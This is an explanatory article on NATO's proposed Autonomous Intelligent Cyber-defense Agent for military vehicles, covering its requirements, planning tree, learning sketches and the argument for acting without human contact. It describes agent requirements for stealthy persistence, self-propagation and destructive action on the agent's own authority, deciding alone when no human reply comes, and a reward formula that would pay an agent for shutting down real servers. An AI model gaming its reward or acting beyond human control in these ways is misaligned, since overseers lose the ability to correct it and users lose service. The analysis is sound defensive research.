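# Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agents in NATO Military Research

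## What the NATO group proposed and the situation it had in mind

An Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) is a proposed program that would run on a military vehicle, ship or drone. It would watch the onboard computers and networks for enemy malware that had already got in, then delete, isolate or deceive that malware, mostly without a person directing it.

The proposal comes from IST-152, a research group that NATO's Science and Technology Organization started in September 2016 under the title "Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense and Resilience". Its members were scientists from 11 countries, and they worked until September 2019, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019). Paul Théron of the French company Thales and Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory, which published the group's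 reports, both took part. Other contributors came from universities in Rome, Brno and Warsaw, an engineering school in Bordeaux and NATO's cyber defense center in Tallinn.

The group held an unclassified workshop in Prague on 18–20 October 2017, open to NATO's partner countries. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the workshop under eight questions. Most concern engineering, such as what data the agent could observe and how it would plan, but one is how to keep the agent from taking unwanted destructive actions. *Initial Reference Architecture of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Mancini and colleagues, 2018) followed in March 2018 with a first version of the design, for a single military vehicle. The fullest statement is *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release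 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), published in September 2019. It runs to 154 pages, about twice the length of the first release, and extends the design to any single vehicle, vessel or unmanned aircraft and the computers on board. *An introductory preview of Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent reference architecture, release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2020) condenses the report for a defense-modeling journal. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) describes a first prototype, which an AICA International Working Group built in 2021.

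In the 2018 release, Kott and colleagues wrote that without such agents NATO's command, communications and intelligence systems "will not survive an encounter" with a determined and technically sophisticated enemy. In the 2019 release, they said only that the agents would make survival more likely. This weaker claim is easier to defend, since by their own account no agent with these capabilities was yet available to try.

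The group's stated aim was for agents from different NATO nations to work together. It reasoned that agents would be far more likely to do so if nations bought or built them from one reference architecture, a common template of a system's parts and their connections. It offered the 2019 report as a starting point for buying such agents. Two agents from different countries can share a warning only if they have the same way of finding each other, proving who they are and exchanging messages. However, the 2019 report only names some candidate communication standards and leaves the exchange protocol, the negotiation process and the mechanism for discovering other agents to later research. Théron and Kott call the architecture "very preliminary" and estimate that daily military use is at least 10 to 15 years away.

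### The assumed situation

The group narrowed its problem to one platform. The platform carries one or more computers linked to sensors and to actuators (the devices that move its physical parts), and it relies heavily on each computer. Enemy malware has already compromised at least one of these computers, or is suspected of having done so. Théron and Kott therefore state that AICAs will not prevent malware from penetrating a platform's systems.

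Kott and colleagues give no estimate of how likely such an infection is beyond a "significant probability that cannot be ignored". They cite a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, which found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapons programs that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017. The review is good evidence that an enemy could get in, but it doesn't show how often malware would reach a particular vehicle in the field and stay there.

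The platform is also cut off much of the time, because the enemy may be jamming its radio links or its own side may be keeping radio silence to avoid detection. It then can't be defended in the usual way, in which local sensors send data to a central site where analysts find the malware and order a remedy. The group considers it unrealistic to expect a vehicle's crew to have the skill or time for cyber defense, and an unmanned platform has no crew. The group therefore concludes that software on the platform must defend it, mostly on its own.

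In *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018) reserve the agents for communications, weapons, onboard automated machinery, and command systems in combat. They leave office systems, and command systems in peaceful circumstances, to conventional monitoring centers. They also point out that specialists can fully examine an isolated platform only when it is back at base, during maintenance and preparation for the next operation.

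### The maintenance-infection example

In the main worked example of the 2019 report, routine maintenance is also when a vehicle is infected, as it stands in laager (a defensive encampment). The example involves three of the vehicle's systems. The vehicle management system lets a human or an autopilot steer. The battle management system handles orders, the vehicle's status, and friendly and enemy positions. The communications system holds the radio and satellite links to the outside world. A shared data line, called a bus, connects the three systems. Each system hosts its own AICA, and no master agent is in charge.

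The primary infection starts with malware already on the maintenance equipment. When technicians connect that equipment to the vehicle, the malware moves into the vehicle management system. The AICA there does not stop it, but it logs the session, including access, file transfers and changes to configuration files.

Once the technicians have unplugged their equipment, the malware begins reconnaissance by recording network traffic to identify what else is on the bus. It has no advance information about where the battle management system is, so it probes for open ports (the numbered entry points through which programs accept network connections) that such systems commonly use. When it finds the system, it scans it for weaknesses. The AICA in the vehicle management system detects the scan, alerts the agents in the target systems and warns its own host, which starts diagnostics. A command node,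 the human or automated point that directs agents when it can reach them, is notified by radio that the vehicle's readiness may have suffered.

The malware detects the diagnostics and begins its attack. It moves into the files of the battle management system, selects a suitable exploit and runs its code, which alters a configuration file. The AICA in that system recognizes that the change was made outside scheduled maintenance or without authorization, so it triggers more diagnostics and sends a second notice to the command node. Another AICA there registers the growing number of alerts and queries the agents on the vehicle. The malware next tries to hijack a radio channel in the communications system. It fails because the AICA in that system has already received two warnings and has instructed its host to refuse any configuration change without the elevated privileges that recovery procedures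 require. The malware then goes back to scanning for other targets.

In the recovery stage, the agents isolate their systems from the vehicle's buses and start automated diagnostics and repair. The maintenance team, now alerted, starts its own investigation and finds the malware. The agents examine the system logs, reconstruct the chain of events, and identify the maintenance equipment as the likely source.

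The story supports placing agents in several systems at once reasonably well, since a warning about a scan in one system protects the radio in another. But it is a mild test of the concept. The vehicle never leaves the laager, its outside link works throughout, and people with the right skills are on hand to find the malware. These conditions are nearly the opposite of those the group assumes. The agents warn, refuse and isolate, but don't destroy anything. The authors concede that the vehicle was lucky, and add that on a mission the agents might have to keep it going with degraded capabilities or restore it with minimal human help.

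### Definitions and requirements

The group takes its basic terms from artificial intelligence. An *agent* is software, or a collection of software, that resides on one or more computing devices, perceives its environment, and acts on that environment and on itself to achieve its goals. The environment includes the hardware, the vehicle, the malware, the people who communicate with the agent, and any other agents it can find.

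A *percept* is a piece of information that the agent obtains about its environment or a change in it. The port scan in the laager is a percept for the first AICA. The group also lists a change to the file system and a signal that someone has interacted with a fake web page used as bait. An *action* is anything the agent can carry out on its environment. It might check the integrity of the file system, plant a false password file that raises an alarm when someone opens it, or run a suspicious file in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the file can do little harm. Messages to people or other agents are also actions, so the agents in the example act whenever they send an alert.

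The *state* is the set of values of the environment's attributes. The agent generally does not know the state fully or accurately and must infer at least part of it. In the laager, for instance, the agents observe a scan and an altered file and must infer that an intruder is present. A *plan* is a sequence or branching graph of actions that the agent generates to turn the current state into a more desirable one. It can be conditional, with intermediate decisions that depend on what the agent perceives, or temporal, with constraints on when each action happens. Separate functions inside the agent handle sensing, planning, execution, collaboration and learning.

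The 2019 report lists 17 requirements for an AICA on a physical platform. The agent's task is to protect the platform's computerized functions from malicious code, keeping them available and intact. The group leaves it to other monitoring systems or people to notice when the platform is physically misbehaving. Fourteen of the requirements use "shall", which conventionally marks a binding requirement in engineering specifications, and three use "should", which marks a desirable one.

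| Subject | The agent shall | The agent should |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Work without outside support when necessary, including when links are limited or unavailable; maintain its own model of its environment; observe all relevant traffic; observe and influence every computing element under its protection, including those in sensors and actuators; make plans that are neither trivial nor obvious to the adversary | Collaborate with friendly agents when a need arises and conditions permit; learn autonomously, especially about enemy malware, both offline and online |
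| Stealth | Reside on the platform persistently and stealthily; detect malware while remaining minimally observable to it | |
| Survival | Operate effectively in an environment that malware has compromised; resist compromise itself; function with limited memory and processing power and under special physical conditions of temperature, air pressure and G-forces | |
| Destructive action | Destroy or degrade malware; delete or quarantine software and data on its own authority, within the rules of engagement (orders fixed in advance about what it may do); assess the risks and benefits of doing so | |
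| Control | Allow a remote or local human controller to observe, direct and modify its actions, when a need arises and circumstances permit; on request, report data from which a controller can judge its trustworthiness | |
| Copying | Propagate itself only under exceptional and well-specified conditions of military necessity | Be able to propagate itself to a remote, friendly computer |

The requirement on copying uses both words, making the ability desirable and the restriction on its use binding. Learning is a "should" in the list, but a later chapter of the same report says the agent "must be capable of autonomous learning" because the enemy's malware and methods change quickly. A builder could not tell whether an agent with fixed knowledge would comply.

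The list also sets no figures for detection rate, reaction time, memory budget or the maximum number of false positives (harmless software that an agent wrongly judges hostile). Under the stealth requirement, the agent must minimize the chance that malware will detect it, but the list doesn't define how low that chance must be. Two nations could therefore both claim to have met the requirements with agents of very different quality. That may be tolerable in an early architecture, but a buyer would need numbers to use the list as a purchasing specification.

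### How the AICA differs from related systems

Before 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had already run the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between cyber defense systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Theron and colleagues listed one of those systems, Mayhem, as related research. Kott and colleagues write in the 2019 report that the contest's systems are meant to find and fix vulnerabilities in friendly software, whereas an AICA is meant to find and defeat the adversary's malware.

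In the laager example, a system like Mayhem might have found and repaired the flaw in the battle management system before the malware could exploit it, but it would not have removed the malware that had already come aboard with the maintenance equipment. The two approaches look complementary, and nothing in the group's argument rules out using both on one platform.

Collaborative intrusion detection, in which several detectors pool their observations to recognize an attack that none of them can see whole, is a closer relative. The agents in the laager do roughly this when they pass on warnings. The group treats it as a possibly useful capability of an AICA but not its central purpose. An AICA also has to defeat the malware it detects, and the need for stealth could rule out extensive collaboration. As far as the group knew, nobody had previously discussed an agent with the AICA's purposes,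 capabilities and architecture. The group also acknowledges large literatures on software agents, multiagent systems and intrusion detection on individual computers, so its claim to novelty is best read as applying to the combination rather than the parts.

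## How the agent observes, plans, acts and learns

To defeat malware and not just detect it, an AICA has to get from an observation to an action, and then find out whether the action worked. Kott and colleagues split this work into five functions, following the general agent design in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*:

- *Sensing and world state identification* collects data and infers what is happening.
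- *Planning and action selection* draws up possible responses and picks one.
- *Action execution* carries out the response and checks its effects.
- *Collaboration and negotiation* handles exchanges with other agents, the command node and people.
- *Learning* uses experience to improve the other four.

A small example from the group's planning chapter helps trace one decision through these functions. A vehicle is in combat. One of its system files has changed, and the agent has detected an unfamiliar type of radio transmission. The agent can do nothing, shut down one radio (radio Y), or shut down the entire computer system.

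### Working out the situation

During sensing, the agent collects data from its own memory and functions, the host computer, and the surrounding network and systems. It would notice the changed file by computing the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and comparing it with the hash on record. The agent then puts the data into a common format, links related records and drops duplicates. It cleans messages from other agents and the command node in the same way, because an enemy could use them to feed the agent false data.

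World state identification can run up to four processes on the cleaned data. One checks whether the agent is inside a virtual machine or a debugger, which could mean that someone is trying to reverse-engineer it. Another labels files and processes as friendly or hostile. A third detects anomalies by comparing the data with a baseline of normal behavior. The last combines all this into an updated estimate of the world state. Evidence of an intruder goes into the estimate as an *indicator of compromise*.

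All of this depends on knowing what normal operation looks like. The group thinks a baseline is attainable because most army systems have precisely defined operating parameters. That is plausible for a vehicle's data bus but less so for a radio in combat, where an unfamiliar transmission might come from malware or from a crew doing something it has never had to do before.

A timeline in the report shows how incomplete the agent's picture of an attack can be. Malware enters the vehicle management system during maintenance, and the agent doesn't detect it. When the malware connects to the battle management system, the agent flags both systems as possibly compromised, and a failed integrity check then raises its confidence that the battle management system is compromised. The malware next connects to the communications system, which the agent also flags, but the agent doesn't detect the takeover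 of that system. It gives the vehicle management system the highest probability of compromise only after the vehicle starts to respond abnormally. The radio hijack that failed in the laager story succeeds here, and the agent never confirms it. The agent therefore has to plan from an estimate that may be seriously wrong.

### The four data services

The functions draw on four stores of knowledge, which the group calls data services because they also process what they hold. The right-hand column applies them to the combat case, only as an illustration.

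| Data service | Contents | In the combat case |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Descriptions of the agent, the protected systems, their surroundings and known threats, in normal and degraded condition | The correct hash of each system file; the permitted radio links |
| Current state and history | The latest estimate of the situation and a dated record of earlier ones | In combat, file changed, unknown transmission |
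| World dynamics | Patterns by which one state leads to another, each with a confidence estimate | What tends to follow when radio Y goes off |
| Goals | Rules that define the mission and limit the agent's actions | Keep the weapons working; protect the crew |

The agent could compute its world model on board, which takes memory and processing power, or download it periodically from outside. If it relies on downloads, an agent on a platform that is out of contact for long would be working from an old model.

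Goals get the least attention. Kott and colleagues list the goal service but describe only the other three. The definition in the table comes from Théron and Kott, who give the service one sentence. Neither publication explains how to write a goal in a form that a program can calculate with, although the agent needs such a form to select actions.

The group also defines "state" in two different ways. Its opening definitions treat a state as a set of values describing the environment, while the chapter on data services defines the current state as the distance between the world as it is and the world as it should be. An agent needs the values to predict what happens next and the distance to judge how bad things are. If it stored only the distance, it could not tell a dead radio from an altered file when both were equally far from normal.

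### The planning tree

Planning has access to a repertoire of actions, a kind of dictionary that lists each action with its preconditions. It uses two functions:

- *f_a(s)* takes a state *s* and returns the set of actions that are feasible in it.
- *f_w(s, a)* takes a state *s* and an action *a* and returns the set of states that may follow, possibly with a probability for each.

The agent applies *f_a* to the current state, then applies *f_w* to each action that comes back. It repeats both steps on every predicted state, and the result is a tree whose branches alternate between actions and states. A path through the tree is a plan, which Planning passes on as a sequence of action-state pairs. (The report's list of symbols swaps things around, making *f_a* a set of possible plans and *f_w* a set of feasible actions. The definitions in the planning chapter are the ones that work, since otherwise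 nothing in the tree would predict consequences.)

In the combat case, *f_a* returns the three options. According to the report, one of them, shutting down radio Y, may lead to a state in which the vehicle is still in combat and the file is still altered, but weapon system Z now malfunctions.

Kott and colleagues attach no numbers to this example, so the probabilities and values below are invented to show how the agent could use the tree to choose an action. A value of 1 means a state serves the agent's goals perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't serve them at all. The expected value of an action is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

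| Action | Possible future state | Probability (invented) | Value (invented) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Malware disrupts the vehicle's systems | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| | Nothing further happens | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Shut down radio Y | Malware loses its outside link; the vehicle fights on | 0.7 | 0.7 | |
| | Weapon system Z malfunctions | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Shut down everything | Malware stops; the vehicle cannot fight | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

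Shutting down the radio has the highest expected value, but a second layer of the tree can improve on it. Suppose that *f_a* offers a restart of the weapon's computer after the malfunction, with an even chance of raising the value to 0.6 or leaving it at 0.2. That branch is now worth 0.4 instead of 0.2. If no follow-up helps in the other branches, the plan to shut down radio Y and restart the weapon's computer if the weapon malfunctions is worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61.

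The ranking is sensitive to the guessed probabilities. If the agent put the chance of disruption after doing nothing below about 36 percent instead of at 60, doing nothing would be the best choice. Somebody has to supply that probability. The report's planning chapter relies on *f_w* to predict future states, but its learning chapter calls it "extremely unlikely" that a sufficiently complete model of such probabilities can exist for a computer or a network. If the learning chapter is right, the tree might still separate terrible options from tolerable ones, but a gap like the one between 0.61 and 0.42 would mean little.

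The tree also can't include an action that *f_a* leaves out. Elsewhere in the same chapter, an agent discovers a changed system file while its vehicle is in combat and restores it from a backup. Restoring from a backup seems an obvious thing to try here too, but it isn't among the three options.

The probabilities in the table assume that malware does not react to what the agent does, but the group expects malware that adapts. If the agent assumed that the enemy could always bring about the worst listed state, the radio option would score 0.2, full shutdown 0.15 and doing nothing 0.1. The radio option would still come first, but its lead over the runner-up would shrink from 0.13 to 0.05, and the runner-up would be full shutdown instead of doing nothing. An appendix to the report reviews several game-theory methods for reasoning about such an opponent. It also warns that nobody knows how to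 model this adversary's intentions realistically.

### Why the tree needs pruning

A tree with three options at each step is small, but with 20 feasible actions at every step, a five-step plan has 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible action sequences. If each action can lead to three states, the number of paths rises to about 778 million. Kott and colleagues suggest that a practical agent could have thousands of possible actions. *Ask the Expert* (2026), an experiment with defenders in two simulated networks, gives the defender 54 actions in one network and 145 in the other. With 145 actions, there are about 64 billion five-step sequences.

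The group accepts that the agent must probably prune the tree but gives no rule for doing it. A builder could limit the number of steps, ignore unlikely states, or throw out any action that breaks a standing order such as avoiding radio emissions. Limiting the steps is the easiest, but a tree that stops after two steps will not show retaliation at step four. Théron and Kott themselves criticize decision methods that answer a single enemy move and thereby risk retaliation, and they argue that a smart decision is one that wins the battle.

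As an alternative, the report mentions a neural network that produces future states directly from the current state, with *f_a* and *f_w* only implicit. This avoids building the tree, but a person reviewing the decision afterwards would have no list of options to inspect.

### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

The planning component sends plans to action selection one at a time while it looks for others. Action selection compares them mainly on effectiveness, speed and risk, in light of goals whose importance can change with the mission. The group's examples are keeping the vehicle's information intact, keeping the crew safe and achieving the tactical objective. When a vehicle is parked at base and the attack relies on a flaw that its software no longer has, finding out who is attacking matters most. The agent then plants a fake password file and creates more if someone opens it. If the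 vehicle were parked, the value of a full shutdown in the invented table might rise from 0.15 to 0.8, and the same tree would then recommend it.

In an urgent situation, action selection takes one of the first plans it receives. The order in which Planning produces plans therefore matters a great deal, but the report doesn't specify it.

Action selection then removes steps that don't fit the circumstances and adds preparatory or precautionary ones. It sends the first action for execution and notifies the planning component, which discards its outdated plans and plans again from the state the agent then observes. The group also considers letting action selection send out a whole plan without returning to planning. That would be simpler, but the agent could not refine the plan after seeing which of several possible outcomes had occurred.

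Execution runs with administrator privileges and has four parts. In the combat case, *action activation* shuts down radio Y. *Execution monitoring* records whether the command was done, not done or done wrongly. *Effects monitoring* looks for changes in the environment, and would detect the fault in weapon system Z. *Execution adjustment* compares the plan with both kinds of feedback, and either changes how the agent carries out the action or requests a revised plan. If neither is possible, it has the agent contact other agents, the command node or a person.

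The group wants the agent to execute only *atomic* actions, which either complete fully or change nothing, to avoid half-finished operations. This is sensible, but it would not have helped here, because the weapon failed as a result of the radio shutting down exactly as ordered.

The group says it has not studied how an agent revises a plan halfway through. Planning again after each action covers the simple case of an agent working alone. It doesn't settle whether an agent should reverse steps it has already taken, or whose revision prevails when several agents are each executing part of a shared plan. The report mentions that "tactical superiority" might decide such matters but does not develop the idea.

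### One agent or several

An agent can request help from other agents when its world state identification, planning or action selection doesn't produce a usable result. The agents find one another, prove their identities and exchange lists of their services and spare computing capacity. One then sends a request, and the other accepts it, rejects it or makes a counterproposal.

In one of the report's examples, Agent A traces hostile traffic to a malicious service and notices that Agent B's machine is running the same service. It alerts B, which may kill the service at once, finish its current plan first, agree on condition that A takes over one of B's tasks, or ignore the alert. The design permits all four responses but has no rule for choosing among them. The group also left open how agents would negotiate and how several agents would build a plan together.

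How much this gap matters depends on how one builds the agent. Kott and colleagues describe three ways.

In a *society of specialized agents*, each agent performs one function, and together they make up one AICA. One might spot the altered file, another plan the response and another switch off the radio. If the enemy disables the planner, the rest can watch but not respond. The agents would also have to exchange many messages, which could reveal them to the enemy.

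A *multiagent system* is a swarm of complete agents, each capable of every function, that respond to an attack collectively. Losing one agent is less serious, but every computer has to host a complete agent. The report raises but does not answer the questions of what the swarm's collective intelligence would consist of and how it would emerge.

An *autonomous collaborative agent* is also complete, but it defends its own territory alone and contacts other agents only when that is useful and possible. It is unclear how far it would differ from detection agents that already exist or are under development.

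The report recommends none of these and suggests choosing by the systems' classification and layout, their computing capacity, and the required performance and cost. Its chapter on collaboration, however, seems to assume the collaborative agent, since it describes each agent as solving its problem alone and cooperating only to extend its abilities. Théron and Kott write that swarms will implement autonomous cyber defense. For a vehicle under radio silence, the collaborative agent looks like the safer starting point, because it could still work, though less well, without a negotiation protocol, while a society of specialists could not function without reliable exchanges between its members.

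### Learning from past episodes

In the group's sketch, an agent's experience is a running, timestamped record of its actions and percepts. The agent divides this record into episodes and assigns each a value. In one example, valued at −0.09, the agent checks the file system, finds an unexpected file, deletes it, and later observes traffic to the enemy's command point. In another, valued at −0.57, it finds an unexpected file, plants a poisoned password file, and receives an alert from another node.

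The report does not derive these numbers. It offers one simple way to value an episode, in which experts score each percept by how strongly it indicates enemy activity, and the negative of the sum is the episode's value. The report calls this method illustrative and "not really workable". An agent that observed less would detect less enemy activity and so earn a higher value, while a decoy that exposed an intruder would lower the value.

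In *case-based reasoning*, the agent searches its past episodes for a precedent. Suppose it has just taken actions a13 and a76, and its next actions must lead to a state worth at least 0.75. It finds an episode in which a13, a76, a06 and a52 led to a value of 0.83. Because 0.83 is above the threshold, the agent carries out a06 and a52. It can also use the episode to check a plan from the planning tree. If Planning proposes a06 and a52, the agent predicts a value of 0.83.

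This approach is attractive because nobody has to model the whole network. But the example matches only actions, so the agent might have taken a13 and a76 last time against quite different malware. The paper acknowledges that the example leaves out percepts, states and imperfect matches. One good result is also weak evidence that the same actions will work again. The sketches are separate illustrations, not parts of one working learner, and the example's value of 0.83 could not come from the simple scoring method just described, which only produces values of zero or below.

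### Learning the value of the next action

The group's other main sketch uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions work best. A neural network takes in the agent's recent actions and percepts and returns a value for each possible next action. A simplified example has three actions (a1, a2, a3), four percepts and a memory of two time points. The agent took a3 and received percept e1, then took a2 and received e3. The network scores a1 at 0.07, a2 at 0.023 and a3 at 0.79, so the agent takes a3.

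The network learns the value of an action without predicting the state that follows, so it doesn't need the missing probabilities. This makes it an alternative to the planning tree rather than a way of filling it in. In 2018, Theron and colleagues had proposed filling in the tree by having the agent learn both the function that predicts new states and the function that lists feasible actions. An agent could use both the network and the tree, but the report doesn't specify which it would follow if the network gave a3 the highest value and the tree led to a different action.

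The network sketch follows work in which a similar program learned to play Atari arcade games. An appendix to the report gives three reasons why that success might not carry over to cyber defense: there was no simulator to train on, there are more possible actions, and the opponent is stronger than the computer player in a 1980s arcade game. The first reason is much weaker now, because researchers train defenders in CybORG, the simulator used in a series of public contests called the CAGE Challenges. But *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), which uses CybORG, notes that it simplifies the state of real networks, underrepresents user activity and makes attackers and defenders act in an unrealistic sequence.

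Theron and colleagues wanted learning to update the agent's knowledge continually. A year later, Théron and Kott thought that learning on board might need too much memory and processing power, and considered training the agent elsewhere and loading it with smaller databases. Letting an agent change during a mission also raises a question of human command. The report's last sketch goes furthest and has the agent learn the reward function itself, probably from examples set by a human expert or another agent. This would help where nobody can write a good reward function by hand, a task that is hard even for a very small agent.

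### A reward formula and what it could teach

An appendix by Alessandro Guarino, Jana Komárková and James Rowell describes such an agent, a "Hello, World" design named after the first exercise in many programming courses. Their AGENTX lives in a cloud system with database, application and web servers. Its job is to manage *honeypots*, fake servers that lure attackers away from the real ones. It can start and stop honeypots, plant dummy files, quarantine files, and send a "cry for help" to other agents or people. As an option, it can also start and stop real servers. Its reward is:

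R = a × (honey events ÷ security events) + b × (change in resources ÷ total resources) + c × (justified cries for help ÷ false cries for help)

*Honey events* are attacks on the honeypots, and *security events* are detected attacks on the real servers. The change in resources is positive when an action frees computing capacity and negative when it uses some. *Total resources* means the capacity available at that moment. The weights a, b and c set the importance of each term.

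The formula is clearly meant to reward an agent for drawing attackers to the decoys without wasting capacity or raising false alarms. But it doesn't measure whether legitimate users can still reach a server, so it could reward an agent for doing its job badly. In an invented example, a and b are both 1, the honeypots receive 30 attacks and the real servers receive 10, so the first term is 3. If AGENTX stops half of the real servers and attacks on them fall to 5, the first term rises to 6. If the shutdown also frees half as much capacity as was available before, that adds 0.5. The reward more than doubles even though half the service is gone.

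Changing the weights would not fix this, since both terms move in the wrong direction. The resource term gives 0.05 for freeing 10 units when 200 are available, but 0.5 when only 20 are. AGENTX would therefore have the strongest incentive to stop servers when the system was busiest.

The alarm term has a different flaw. It ignores attacks that the agent fails to report. Out of 100 attacks, an agent that sends four justified alerts and one false one has a ratio of 4, while an agent that reports 90 attacks with 30 false alarms has a ratio of 3 and scores lower. The formula also divides by zero when there are no attacks on real servers or no false alarms, which are two of the best possible results.

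A designer could easily repair some of these flaws by removing the option to stop real servers, adding a term for their availability, counting missed attacks, and adding 1 to the denominators. AGENTX is presented as a deliberately simple proof of concept, so the flaws don't count heavily against the wider architecture. But they do show how much the agent depends on its goals, which the architecture specifies least. An agent on a vehicle also couldn't calculate part of its own reward, because it wouldn't know which alarms were justified. The testers would know, because the proposed test network contains only simulated legitimate traffic and attacks.

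### Defensive agents built on language models

Since 2025 many researchers have used large language models to make the same decision. These models already have general knowledge of security that the 2019 design would have to build up. *COHORT* (2026) sorts autonomous defenders into scripted agents, planning agents that reason over a model of the network, reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents. The AICA's tree fits the planning category, and its neural-network sketch fits the reinforcement-learning category.

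The closest recent parallel is *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), in which one lightweight language model handles perception, reasoning, planning and action. Its planning resembles Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising branches instead of building the whole tree. The language model simulates the outcome of a response, as *f_w* does in the AICA design. The paper reports recovery times 23 percent shorter than the baselines' on recorded incidents, but also that the simulation can be slow in complex networks.

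A language model can also propose a plausible action that is wrong or irrelevant to the incident. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) tries to filter out such proposals by fine-tuning the model, giving it current threat information and adding a separate planning step. An AICA that picks from a fixed repertoire can't invent an action, but it may lack one it needs, as the missing backup option showed.

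A language model's computing demands are a serious obstacle on a vehicle. The model chosen in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* needs 16 GiB of memory and takes about 3.69 seconds per new response on a DGX-H100, a data-center machine. The reinforcement-learning agent responds in milliseconds. At 3.69 seconds each, querying the language model about 20 options one after another would take about 74 seconds, and that would cover only the first layer of a tree.

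One way to avoid the demands of running a language model aboard is to use it mainly during training. In *Ask the Expert*, the language model recommends actions for particular computers, and the reinforcement-learning defender earns a bonus for choosing them. The trained defender could in principle then run aboard without the language model. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) instead puts language-model and reinforcement-learning agents together in a simulation where each defender sees only part of the network, communication is limited and all share one reward. Several AICAs defending a vehicle together would face similar conditions.

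## Acting alone when contact is lost or time is short

In their 2019 report, Kott and colleagues define autonomy as an agent's ability to decide and act without outside support when necessary. They still want the agents to work under human control when someone orders it and conditions permit. Their summary of the Prague workshop describes the agents as "partially autonomous".

In an example from the 2019 report, an agent has put an application in a sandbox, where it behaves suspiciously. A program with fixed rules would delete the application if its behavior matched a pattern on a list, and otherwise leave it alone. Such a program can run for months without human contact, but it isn't autonomous in the group's sense, because autonomous software also has to work out a response from its own estimate of the situation. In an appendix to the report, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar treat autonomy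 as a matter of degree, ranging from preset responses for specified events to advanced planning and learning.

A semi-autonomous agent may plan as well, but it leaves some decisions to people. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes one that defers to a human analyst when it has only low to moderate confidence that it has detected a compromise. In the sandbox example, it would ask the analyst whether to delete the application, then wait for an answer.

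The AICA also asks, but it doesn't wait indefinitely. If the command node sends an authenticated reply, the agent checks whether it can carry out the order and answers "will do" or explains why it can't. It then makes a plan that takes into account essential services depending on the application, acts, and reports the result. If no reply comes, it decides for itself. The report doesn't specify how long the agent should wait or the level of confidence below which it should ask. Those two numbers largely determine how autonomous the agent is. Under the same procedure, an agent is close to semi-autonomous if it waits an hour and close to fully autonomous if it waits a second. Thomas and Drašar expect militaries to sort agents into standard classes and restrict each system to certain classes. Militaries would learn little about an agent's autonomy from its class unless the class specified both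 numbers.

### The argument for autonomy

The group's case has five steps:

1. Radio links to the platform will often fail.
2. Attacks will move faster than people can respond.
3. Cyber specialists will be scarce.
4. Defense from a central site will therefore fail.
5. So an agent on the platform must act alone.

Only a failure of links cuts off outside help completely. An attack too fast for people to counter would still be too fast if the links were perfect, and specialists would still be in short supply even if the attacks were also slow.

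The claim about links is plausible for vehicles in combat, though the expected causes of lost contact have changed. In 2019 the group was thinking of enemy jamming and radio silence. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, extends the idea to self-driving cars and industrial robots, and expects sophisticated malware to degrade or spoof the link as one of its first actions. A vehicle under radio silence can still listen, so a command node could send it orders even though the agent couldn't report back. A spoofed link is more dangerous than a lost one, because the agent may receive orders that the enemy wrote. The agent can also cut itself off. To keep it hidden, the group would have it read its sensors only on demand, and concedes that this could stop external orders from reaching it.

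None of these works gives figures for how often links fail or how long the outages last. Kott and colleagues call contact "limited and intermittent", which could mean a gap of five minutes or five days. In a five-minute gap, the agent could contain a slow infection and ask for instructions afterwards. Thomas and Drašar expect agents in buildings and other fixed structures to have enough connectivity, so the argument from lost contact applies mainly to agents on moving platforms.

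How quickly defenders must respond depends on what the malware threatens. *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (2021) gives the example of a missile defense system that may have only a few seconds to react to a compromise and recover. Kott wants responses within seconds or less for hijacked cars at high speed and planes in the air. No remote team could diagnose malware and agree on a remedy that quickly. But malware that collects position reports, or waits for a particular mission, may give defenders hours to respond. Even in the laager example, the malware had to do reconnaissance before it could attack.

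Short deadlines also favor simpler software than the AICA. Kott writes that when there is no time to reason, the agent may have to resort to "condition-action" rules, which tie a condition directly to a response. The shorter the deadline, the stronger the case for using a rule that engineers have tested beforehand instead of an agent that searches a tree of plans. Lost contact favors the agent that can plan, because a platform that is alone for days will probably meet situations that no rule covers.

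### Recent evidence on speed

Recent accounts of AI-assisted attacks support the claim that human approval can be too slow, at least on ordinary networks. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes automated tools that let even low-skilled attackers launch attacks that change form in real time, before an analyst has acknowledged the alert. According to the article, slow responses are due more to policy than to weak tools, since in most monitoring centers a person still has to approve isolating a compromised server.

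According to MeriTalk, Brian Hermann, who leads cyber acquisition at the US Defense Information Systems Agency, says that adversaries already use AI and that automation which always needs a person in the loop is no longer enough. He wants AI tools that make some defensive decisions in real time. He also says the Pentagon isn't ready to allow this at scale, because it doesn't yet know how to accredit such decisions or make sure that an adversary hasn't hijacked or poisoned the AI. He would start by having people approve the response rules that an AI proposes, and later let some rules take effect immediately. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) contrasts reactive defenses that rely on predefined playbooks and human intervention with AI agents that adapt their response.

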